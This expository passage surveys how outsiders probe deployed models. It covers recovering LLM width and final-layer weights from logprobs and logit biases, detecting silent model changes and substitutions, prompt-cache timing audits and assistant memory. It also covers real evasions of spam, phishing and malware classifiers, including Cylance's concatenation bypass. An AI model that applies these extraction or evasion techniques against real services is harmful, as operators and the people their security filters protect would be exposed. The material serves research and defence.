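Suppose an outsider sees the scores for the three prompts but neither $W$ nor the hidden vectors. The scores for C are those for B minus those for A, on every line. The scores for a fourth prompt would also be a combination of those for A and B, because each hidden vector has only two numbers. The number of responses needed to build all the others is the *rank* of the table of scores, and here it equals the width. In general, $n$ responses placed side by side form a matrix $Q = WH$, where $H$ holds the $n$ hidden vectors. The rank of $Q$ can't exceed $d$, and it reaches $d$ once the outsider has sent enough varied prompts.

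An outsider can also recover the final layer $W$ from the same responses, but not uniquely. Columns A and B could serve as $W$, since every response is a combination of them. For any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$, replacing $W$ with $WG$ and $h$ with $G^{-1}h$ gives the same scores, so no query can distinguish the two pairs.

In a real model, rounding errors make every response slightly independent of the rest. The outsider therefore computes the matrix's *singular values*, which measure how much the responses vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this on public models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For a model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, it came at 757 instead of the official 768, which they traced to the model effectively using only 757 dimensions.

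### What it cost to measure OpenAI's models

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned *logprobs* (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five most likely tokens, but not raw scores. It also let customers add a bias to any token's score. This was enough to recover the relative scores of the other tokens, because within one response a logprob is the score minus a constant, so the difference between two logprobs equals the difference between the two scores.

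If the toy model's API shows only the top two words, its output for prompt A includes "always", which leads with a score of 4, but omits "never", which scores −1. A customer can add a bias of 10 to "never", raising its score to 9. The API then reports logprobs of −0.01 for "never" and −5.01 for "always". The biased score for "never" is therefore 5 above the score for "always", and subtracting the bias of 10 puts its original score 5 below. With five visible tokens, the customer can keep one as the reference and measure four others per query.

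Carlini and colleagues used this method on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | \$1 | \$4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | \$2 | \$12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | \$2 | \$12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | \$200 | \$2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | \$800 | \$8,000 (estimate) |

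OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish two of them. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. This evidence is much stronger than what outsiders have for most claims about private systems, because OpenAI checked the answers.

Carlini and colleagues recovered nothing before the final layer and saw no obvious way to do so. In LLaMA 7B, a public model with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, the final layer holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. The methods that recover small ReLU networks can't recover the other 98%, partly because they rely on changing the input by tiny amounts, and a prompt can only change by whole tokens.

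Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers favour powers of two and about 500 faulty responses would have inflated the figure. That is plausible, but Carlini and colleagues withheld the number that might have tested it. Their guess that the model had about 7 billion parameters is weaker because, as they point out, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, could have the same width and be far larger.

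### Telling one kind of update from another

Finlayson and colleagues call the set of all score lists a model can produce its *image*. In the toy model, it consists of every combination of columns A and B. The image depends only on $W$, so an outsider can compare it before and after an update for a clue to what the operator changed.

Suppose the operator adds a hidden instruction, and prompt A now produces the hidden vector (4, 3). The scores change from (1, 2, 3, −1, 4) to (4, 3, 7, 1, 11). The new list is A plus B, so the image is unchanged. If the operator has also retrained the final layer, changing the row for "always" from (2, 1) to (2, 2), the last score becomes 14. The first four scores still fit A plus B, but that sum gives 11 for the fifth, so no combination of the old columns matches the new response.

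| What the outsider sees | Interpretation by Finlayson and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Same scores, same image | no update |
| New scores, same image | changed hidden prompt, or partial update |
| New scores, image changed in only a few directions | LoRA update |
| New scores, new image | full retraining |

*LoRA* is a cheap form of fine-tuning that restricts each change to a few directions.

The researchers tested the idea behind this scheme on Pythia, a public model whose developers saved copies throughout training. A set of scores from one copy fitted only that copy's image, not even the images of the copies saved just before and after it. They didn't test the whole scheme on known updates to a commercial service, and they left an efficient test for LoRA to future work.

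The method would also misclassify some updates. LoRA often changes only the attention layers and leaves $W$ unchanged, and such an update would look like a new hidden prompt. Extensive retraining that kept the final layer fixed would look the same. An unchanged image therefore rules out a change to $W$ but doesn't reveal how much else is different. The method is better at identifying where an update was made than how large it was, and it can't identify the data or feedback that caused it.

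### Detecting a silent change from text

Operators do change their services without telling customers. In 2025, modified hidden prompts went live in xAI's Grok on three occasions. The same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's responses for weeks before anyone found them. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for such changes that needs only text. The tester collects completions of the same prompts from two sources, such as an API and the published weights, or the same API in two different months. The test counts the positions at which two completions have the same token (or the same character, if the API returns plain text) and compares the average counts:

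$$\text{distance} = \bar k_{PP} + \bar k_{QQ} - 2\bar k_{PQ}$$

If two completions from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two from different sources agree at 9, the distance is $12 + 12 - 18 = 6$. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the completions between the two sources many times and recalculates the distance each time. If only 1% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the sources probably differ.

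With 25 prompts, ten completions of each, and the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test typically detected 77% of models that the researchers had watermarked or *quantized*, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money. The test was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in precision, from 32 to 16 bits.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, at less than \$1 per audit, and flagged 11. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would expect about 0.3 false alarms among 31 services. One Perplexity service differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo does. The test can't determine why a service differs, and a difference doesn't necessarily mean a worse model.

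Outsiders have no published weights for GPT or Claude, so they can only compare each service's behaviour with its past behaviour. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice in two months, under the same API name, found that its balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Such comparisons need a baseline for ordinary variation. In an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answers from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when researchers repeated a question.

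### Cheap monitoring

A test that costs \$1 is too expensive to repeat every hour on hundreds of services. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) cut the cost by sending a single letter, "x", and asking for one token with its logprobs. The logprobs vary between requests because of differences in hardware and in the other requests being processed, but averages over several requests are steady enough to reveal a single step of fine-tuning.

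*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in services that return only text. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the highest-scoring token. If two tokens are almost exactly tied, tiny numerical variations decide between them, and repeated requests return both. The method uses prompts that produce such ties, called *border inputs*. Suppose an update raises one of the two scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%, so the other token almost never appears.

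When a monitor sends a tied prompt three times, all three responses will be the same token in a quarter of cases, even if nothing has changed. The chance of this happening for all of five such prompts is about one in a thousand, so the researchers used five prompts with three requests each.

| Method | What the API must return | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | text | 0.67 | \$146 |
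| Logprob tracking | logprobs | 0.92 | \$0.14 |
| Border inputs | one token at temperature zero | 0.90 | \$2.20 |

The *AUC* is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher alarm score than an unchanged one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices. The border-input figure comes from a larger set of models, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

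Logprob tracking ran on 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public and none in OpenAI's 19 services. The researchers wrote to some of the operators, but xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms, but probably few were, because the threshold was strict, at 12 standard deviations above the normal level.

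The border-input study checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Only one change is firmly confirmed, because it matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different 14-billion-parameter model.

### When only some requests go to a cheaper model

An operator who wants to hide a substitution can send only some requests to the cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this among the ways to make substitution harder to detect, along with recognising test questions and answering them with the advertised model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this partial substitution dilution and treats the share of requests diverted as a quantity to estimate.

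Operators can make a model substitution harder to detect by diverting only some requests, because model equality testing uses a squared distance. If a full substitution would produce a distance of 6, diverting 10% of requests produces 0.06, so a tester needs many more samples to detect it.

Newer papers report their tests' false-alarm rates in detail. *API-TAIL* (2026) evaluates a likelihood-based test on 17 ordinary services for Qwen models and nine for Gemma models. With 200 queries, the highest false-alarm rate across four sets of trials was 6.9%. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) instead uses passive observation, scoring the replies in ordinary conversations. In 340 honest sessions with local models, its false-alarm rate was 2 to 7% at the looser setting and at most 2% at the stricter one. However, a score that measures the exact probability of each reply rejected every session in which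 only the temperature had changed, which is a false alarm for someone who wants to know whether the model is genuine.

Model substitution is a problem among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compares three of them with the official services. A fingerprinting tool and model equality testing both indicated that the models one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed from the originals.

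### Other people's prompts in the cache

A service can hold state that affects the speed of a response but not its content. Processing a long prompt takes a lot of computation, so many operators store the intermediate results and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. This *prompt caching* shortens the wait for the first token. If all customers share one cache, a fast response may mean that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

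Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used their own accounts to test whether services share cached prompts between users. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and timed the response. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for completely new prompts to see whether the matching prompts got faster responses. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. Each test cost at most \$8.44.

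An audit in September and October 2024 detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared a cache among all customers. Anthropic and OpenAI documented that their chat models shared caches only within a customer's organisation, and the audit found the same. It missed DeepSeek's cache, which the company had announced, because the timings there didn't differ measurably. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that no cache exists.

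The timings also showed that one of OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, was a "decoder-only" transformer, a detail OpenAI had not disclosed. The model responded faster to prompts that shared a beginning with earlier ones but had different endings, which meant it was reusing its calculations for the shared part. This is possible only if each token's calculation ignores the tokens after it, as in a decoder-only transformer.

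Confirming a guess about someone's prompt is much easier than recovering an unknown one. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct prompts token by token and failed. They couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token, and they couldn't simply repeat the measurement, because testing a guess put it into the cache. An error at any step also ruined the rest of the reconstruction.

At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, and OpenAI closed the shared cache for its embedding model. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers now separate caches by account or organisation. Fahey also identifies a possible gap with OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many providers. OpenRouter can use shared organisational credentials, so a provider might treat all OpenRouter customers as one organisation.

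### What assistants remember

Consumer assistants such as ChatGPT save facts from one conversation and use them in later ones. These saved facts are the personal part of the state, like the part of Gmail's filter that learned from each user's corrections. Querying them requires access to the account, but researchers can study how this memory works in accounts they control or in records that users donate.

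OpenAI's help pages, reproduced in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) as they stood in January 2026, describe part of the update rule for ChatGPT's memory. According to these pages, ChatGPT may save details without being asked, but OpenAI has trained it not to save sensitive information unless the user explicitly requests it. Users do see it save details without being asked. In one example, a user mentioned liking work-life balance, and the app announced that it had updated its memory.

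The second describes an aim of training, which is harder to check. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) offers a way to check it for health information. Users' exported records mark each memory update, so the researchers searched the message just before each update for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. If they found none, ChatGPT had probably saved the memory without being asked. The matching has to tolerate typing errors without mistaking a question such as "do you remember the news?" for a command.

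The memory page that a user can open may not show everything. For *FORGETMENOT* (2026), researchers gave five assistants 83 personal attributes, then compared what the memory page listed with what the assistant disclosed:

| Assistant | Listed on the memory page | Disclosed in reply to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini | none | 16.9% |
| Copilot | none | 18.1% |
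| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% |

Questions about specific attributes revealed 21.2% more on average than the memory page did. The gap was largest for ChatGPT and smallest for Claude.

*FORGETMENOT* concludes that users can see only a fraction of what these assistants store. The evidence for some undisplayed state is fairly good for Gemini and Copilot, which listed nothing but still disclosed 14 and 15 attributes, respectively. But a correct answer doesn't show where the fact came from. The assistant might have saved it as a memory, found it in old conversations, or inferred it from other information about the user. Someone who wants to delete the fact may therefore not succeed by clearing the memory page, which would remove only the saved memory.

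This suggests that the memory page doesn't show everything ChatGPT can recall. None of it directly contradicts OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT may save things without being asked.

### What still works in late 2026

After Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Hiding the logprobs alone would not have stopped it, because a customer who can set biases can raise a token's score until the model outputs that token, and the bias required reveals how far the score was below the top one. The most efficient version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score. Removing the bias setting is more effective, and in 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way around it.

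Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that by July 2026 most commercial providers had removed the bias setting and returned at most the logprob of the token the model chose. To get around this, they send each of many strange prompts repeatedly, so that the model picks a wide variety of tokens, and keep only the tokens that turned up for every prompt. These tokens give a complete table of scores, whose rank reveals the width as before. Response times then help to estimate the number of layers and parameters.

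This method is far less accurate than the original attack. On 32 public models, its width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%, even when the width was accurate. It also needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters. At \$1 per million tokens, that would cost over \$200,000, compared with the \$800 that Carlini and colleagues spent on their most expensive width measurement.

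If a service still accepts biases, rounding can reveal the absolute size of the scores, which would stay hidden in exact arithmetic. Computers store large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so how a score is rounded when a bias is added depends on its absolute size. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used this to recover a pair of absolute scores in at most 52 queries, without seeing any probabilities. They worked with 11 public models, not live services, and had to know the range of possible scores.

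The next step, recovering more detail about the final layer, looks infeasible for large models. Most models scale the hidden vector to a standard length before the final layer, which confines the scores to the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, recovered this surface, along with more detail about the final layer, for a model with a width of 64. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model with a width of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long.

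Outsiders can estimate a model's size without the scores by testing what it has memorised. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses obscure facts, on the theory that a model needs more parameters to store more of them. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, uses memorised passages to set a lower bound on size. Both calibrate their estimates on public models, so the estimates could be wrong for a model trained in an unusual way.

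Detecting changes is still practical, but in fewer circumstances than before. In 2025, 23% of the services that responded through OpenRouter returned logprobs. That September, requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, which makes one-token checks more expensive. The border-input researchers found usable prompts for 78% of 131 services in their 2026 study, but they had chosen cheap services, at no more than \$0.50 per million tokens on average. They also couldn't monitor two services that hid the model's reasoning, because customers never received the first token.

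## How real attackers obtained their knowledge

Most of the outsiders in the earlier sections were researchers who wanted to know how a system worked and could spend months finding out. An attacker only needs to get a message, file or web page past a filter, or to make a useful copy of someone else's product. Attackers will look for the easiest way to do this. Evidence about how they do it comes from security advisories, demonstrations against commercial products and surveys of people who build learning systems.

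### Scores in a returned message

In 2019 it emerged that outsiders could see the scores that Proofpoint's mail filter for organisations gave to messages. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, anyone who collected these scores could build a "copy-cat" model, study it, and write messages that the real filter would score favourably.

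The filter wrote its scores into the headers, the technical lines at the top of a message. Headers normally go to the recipient, but some organisations let mail for nonexistent addresses through to a second server, which returned it to the sender with the scores attached. In the Bugtraq argument of 2004, Straw had worried that rejection codes would help spammers probe a mail system, and these bounces also gave them numerical scores.

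A surrogate trained on such scores captures part of the filter's state at the time, namely which kinds of message it scored well or badly, but not how Proofpoint would change the filter next. Proofpoint relied largely on this limitation in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), writing that it updates its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also run a newer engine that updates in real time and separately for each recipient. It added that the product did not use the copied score, an interim figure, directly to block spam. Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 and advised customers to reject mail for invalid addresses before it could bounce.

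The five-minute updates are a weaker defence than they sound, because a new rule against this morning's spam may not change the score of an ordinary business phrase. Retraining worked for Lowd and Meek because they retrained on spam that already contained the attacker's good words. The engine that adapts to each recipient is a better defence, because an attacker can learn little about one user's corrected filter by testing on a new Gmail account. In its reply, Proofpoint also disclosed a part of the update rule that no surrogate could have revealed.

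### Models on the attacker's own computer

Chrome's phishing filter runs inside the browser, so Liang, Su and colleagues could reverse-engineer it on their own machine (*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, 2016). It was a logistic model with 2,130 weighted rules, each based on a few page features, such as words in the text or parts of the address. They read the weights from the memory of a running copy.

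Google had disguised the features by *hashing* them, which replaces each one with the output of a function that nobody knows how to reverse. An attacker can still hash a guess and see whether the result matches. The researchers took their guesses from lists of web addresses and ordinary text, and identified 815 of the 1,009 features. This completely revealed 84.8% of the rules and left only 6% with no known features.

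They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and the latest version of Chrome accepted all of them. Adding six innocent phrases to one imitation of a bank's login page lowered its phishing score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. In log-odds, which a logistic model adds up, the score fell from 6.57 to −0.95, or about 1.25 per phrase. Chrome queried Google's servers about a page only if the local score reached 0.5, so a page that scored lower also avoided the closer check.

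Liang and colleagues learned nearly the whole state but little about the update rule. Google trained the model offline on data the researchers never saw, and Chrome periodically downloaded a new version. Retraining gives less protection here than it did for Proofpoint, because the attacker's browser also downloads the new weights.

Google later added a neural network that classifies an image of the page. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) report in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* that they could bypass it completely with pages that still looked convincing to people.

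The antivirus maker Cylance also shipped its model to customers. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber recovered the model from a copy of the product. The product's logs showed them a score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most harmless. Inside the product, they found a neural network that used 7,000 features of a file and a separate list of exceptions that could override the network.

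Skylight could only guess how Cylance had trained the network, but used that guess to decide where to look for a weakness. The exception list covered a few dozen families of programs, which the network had presumably misclassified. If Cylance had later retrained the network to accept these families, the network might now give too much weight to features typical of them. The researchers added harmless text from one such program to a known hacking tool, and the tool's score rose from −852 to 999.

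Skylight and Cylance disagree about how well the trick worked. Skylight reported success with close to 90% of 384 malicious files. Cylance reported 50% in its own tests, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports that Skylight published without giving Cylance a chance to prepare a fix, and that Cylance denied the bypass was universal, saying it defeated only one of the product's components in certain circumstances.

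Cylance issued a patch within three days that added checks for tampering, limited the influence of features that had become too dominant, and removed those that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates reports of software flaws, still expected attackers to be able to deceive the model using the remaining features, judging by neural networks in other fields. It knew of no public evidence about whether the structure of files makes deception harder. Cylance told the centre that it had "fully remediated" the problem, but in September Skylight wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Skylight could not check the business edition.

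### Copying abilities from answers

An AI company that wants to match a rival's language model can use *distillation*, which *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) defines as training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This doesn't require finding weak points in the rival's model. Developers often distill their own models, but most American AI companies forbid customers from distilling their models to build competing ones.

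In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of requests since at least late 2024. They allegedly got access through the ordinary interfaces, cloud providers, shared subscriptions and grey-market resellers. The advisory also alleges that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

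China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026) quote a ministry spokesperson in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, accused the US government of a double standard, and promised countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies.

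The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development work. Anthropic has separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese labs. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. The claim that large-scale copying took place is more credible than the claim that it explains most of the companies' progress.

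Even a very successful copy need not reveal the original's weights, because it can learn to give similar answers with a different width, vocabulary and number of layers. It reveals even less about how the original will change. Someone who copied the word scores in Peters's two mailboxes would record the same score for "fudge" in both, and couldn't tell from the scores that one more spam message would change that score far more in one mailbox than in the other.

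The advisory lists "supervised fine-tuning (SFT) optimization" and reinforcement learning, both training methods, among the things the companies distilled. This most likely means that the companies used the answers as data for those stages of their own training. A list of abilities is not evidence that they learned how an American company runs the same stages.

Retraining affects companies that distil a model less than it affects spammers, because a distilled model is a product in itself and works just as well after the developer has updated or withdrawn the original.

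### Attackers who hardly study the model

Research on evasion often assumes that the attacker can compute *gradients*, which show how a small change in each part of the input would affect the model's score. Computing them requires the target's weights or a good surrogate. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real attack that had used gradients.

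Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which went to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that phishers have known for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes this sample as more than 9,000 sites that "evaded a commercial detector", but Apruzzese and colleagues reported only that the detector's results were uncertain.

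Phishers can also keep the detector from seeing the phishing page. *CrawlPhish* studies *cloaking*, in which a phishing site shows its real content only to visitors who seem to be human, for example after they complete a task. The researchers built 150 harmless test sites and showed that these techniques could get past browsers' built-in detection. Cloaking requires some knowledge of the system's layout, namely that an automated visitor will come, but no knowledge of the model's weights.

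Trying variants until one works is a form of probing, even without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might change a file at random and keep whichever version scores best. Apruzzese and colleagues' title therefore rules out less than it seems to. They also answer their own question about whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks on network intrusion detectors, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others and adds no new observations.

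Many deployed systems are hard to probe. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers, with the outer ones meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. The result combines all the layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which layer reacted to what. Public prediction services can be difficult targets too. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found attacks on real cloud services less effective than other papers had claimed. Those papers claimed success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries.

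The number of queries is also a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

Suppose that each query costs \$1 in accounts and risk of exposure, that an hour of work costs \$50, and that the winners worked for 20 hours and the third-placed team for five. The winners' attack would then cost \$1,320 and the third-placed team's \$858, so a criminal would prefer the third-placed team's approach. If an AI agent could do the same work for \$2 an hour, the attacks would cost \$360 and \$618, and the winners' more careful approach would be cheaper. On these assumptions, agents would help attackers most where the operator allows few queries, because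 they make it cheaper to think longer about each one.

### What practitioners report

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning. When asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, 24 (17.3%) said yes, but only five of them (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on the learning itself. Three described evasion and two described poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

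Nine of the other replies gave too little detail to classify, six concerned data breaches and four had nothing to do with machine learning. In one of the poisoning cases, workers at a partner company, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

The clearest account of outsiders probing a filter came from a practitioner who was answering a different question. The practitioner had seen users test comments to find out what would trigger the company's abuse and spam models, then share what they learned to help others get through. This is Lowd and Meek's search for good words, done by hand and split among many people. The researchers did not count it as an incident, so it isn't part of the 3.6%.

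*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about what access outsiders had to their systems. Of these, 32.8% let outsiders send queries and see the outputs, while 25.1% gave them no access to anything. The table compares the number of queries that practitioners allowed with the number needed in 40 published studies of model copying.

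| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Studies that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the studies need more than 1,000 queries, but only 24% of the practitioners said they allowed that many. Lowd and Meek's quickest search for good words took about 3,000 queries, so it could have been run against at most that share of the systems.

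Only 4.1% of the practitioners gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which an attacker needs to compute gradients on the target. The true figure may be higher, because the practitioners could report only the access they knew about. A company that ships an encrypted model might well answer that outsiders can't see it, but Skylight needed only a copy of Cylance's product to examine the model inside.

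The survey has other limits, the most important being that it measured what attackers could do rather than what they had done. Only 201 of the 271 answered every question, and the sample leaned towards Europe and North America. Grosse and colleagues dropped a planned question about whether systems hide their confidence scores, so the results don't separate label access from score access. They collected the answers between April and July 2023 and turned away people who only used tools such as ChatGPT, so the figures are weak evidence about today's language-model services.

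### Does a hidden model force attackers to break in?

In a study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Hoffman argues that to deceive a learned defence reliably, an attacker must know a specific flaw in it. That flaw is hard to find from outside if the defence isn't public or widely exposed, so the attacker may have to break into the target's network long before the planned attack, perhaps while the model is still in development, to study the defence or plant a flaw in it. Defenders may in turn break into the attacker's network to learn what to prepare for. Hoffman thinks machine learning could make conflict between states more likely because each side could mistake the other's spying for the start of an attack.

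Hoffman calls this forecast speculative, and the cases so far neither confirm nor refute it. Nobody had to break into Proofpoint, Cylance or Google, but all three sold or gave away their filters to the public, and Hoffman would expect intrusion to be unnecessary in such cases. A defence that a government or bank had built for its own use would be a better test.

Even when a model is hidden, attackers don't have to break in and study it. The phishing pages in Apruzzese and colleagues' sample confused a detector simply by being unusual, and the people who made them had probably never seen it. Other attackers do break in, but then switch the defence off, which doesn't require knowing what it has learned. *Your Security Tools Are the Target Now* (Fuhriman, 2026), an article from a security vendor, cites a count by the firm ESET of nearly 90 tools that ransomware gangs use to disable the programs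 that watch for intruders.

Hoffman's argument is therefore most plausible for state attackers that need to stay hidden for a long time, since disabling a defence may raise an alarm. It also fits an attacker who has only one chance and so can't learn by trial and error. The saboteurs who mislabelled training data were insiders with a grievance rather than spies, but they show that people with access during development can alter a model without querying it.

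### Why the record is skewed

None of this shows what share of attackers learn by probing, because some methods are more likely to be noticed than others. Distillation leaves millions of requests in the target's logs, while someone who reverse-engineers a browser at home leaves no trace there. Suppose 100 attackers probe a service and 100 study a copy on their own machines, and operators notice 20 of the first group and one of the second. Probing will then look 20 times as common as local study, although the two are equally common.

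The Proofpoint, Cylance and Chrome cases are all demonstrations by researchers. They prove that an attack was possible, but not that anyone used it to do harm. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, which reproduces the record from MITRE's *ATLAS*, labels the Cylance case an exercise. Researchers have more reason than criminals to publish their attacks, so a count of published cases is a better guide to which products researchers can obtain and study than to what criminals do.

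Samples taken from a detector can also leave out successful attacks. The 9,000 phishing pages were ones for which the detector had low confidence. A page that it accepted with high confidence would not have gone to the experts, and a phisher who knew the model well would have aimed for that result.

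## Which defences limit what outsiders can learn

An operator can cut off feedback or retrain often, as the spam-filter experiments showed. But a service with customers has to answer their queries, and an attacker can be a customer. The service can make its answers less informative, randomise them, mislead suspected attackers, or limit and monitor queries. All of these can also harm honest users.

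### Coarser outputs

The two-word filter in the theory section has a weight of 2 for "prize", a weight of −1 for "meeting" and an offset of −1.2. Three queries revealed these values when the filter gave scores to three decimals. If it rounds scores to one decimal, the same three messages score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the equations give weights of 2.23 and −0.81, which are off by 12% and 19%.

Rounding leaves a visible step wherever the score crosses from one rounded value to the next, and the outsider knows the true score at each step. The displayed score changes from 0.6 to 0.7 when the true score is 0.65. A binary search shows that this happens with "prize" at about 0.91, so

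$$0.91\,w_{\text{prize}} + b = \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} = 0.619$$

The outsider gets the other equations from two more searches, for the steps at 0.25 and 0.15. The three searches take seven queries each, so with the three starting messages the outsider needs 24 queries instead of three.

| What the filter returns | Queries | Largest error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Score to three decimals | 3 | under 1% |
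| Score to two decimals | 3 | about 1% |
| Score to one decimal, equations only | 3 | 19% |
| Score to one decimal, binary search | 24 | at most 3% |
| Label only, binary search | 17 | ratio within 2%, scale unknown |

A label is a score rounded to one of two values, so it hides the scale of the weights. Otherwise, rounding only slows the outsider down, because each extra query in a binary search halves the error.

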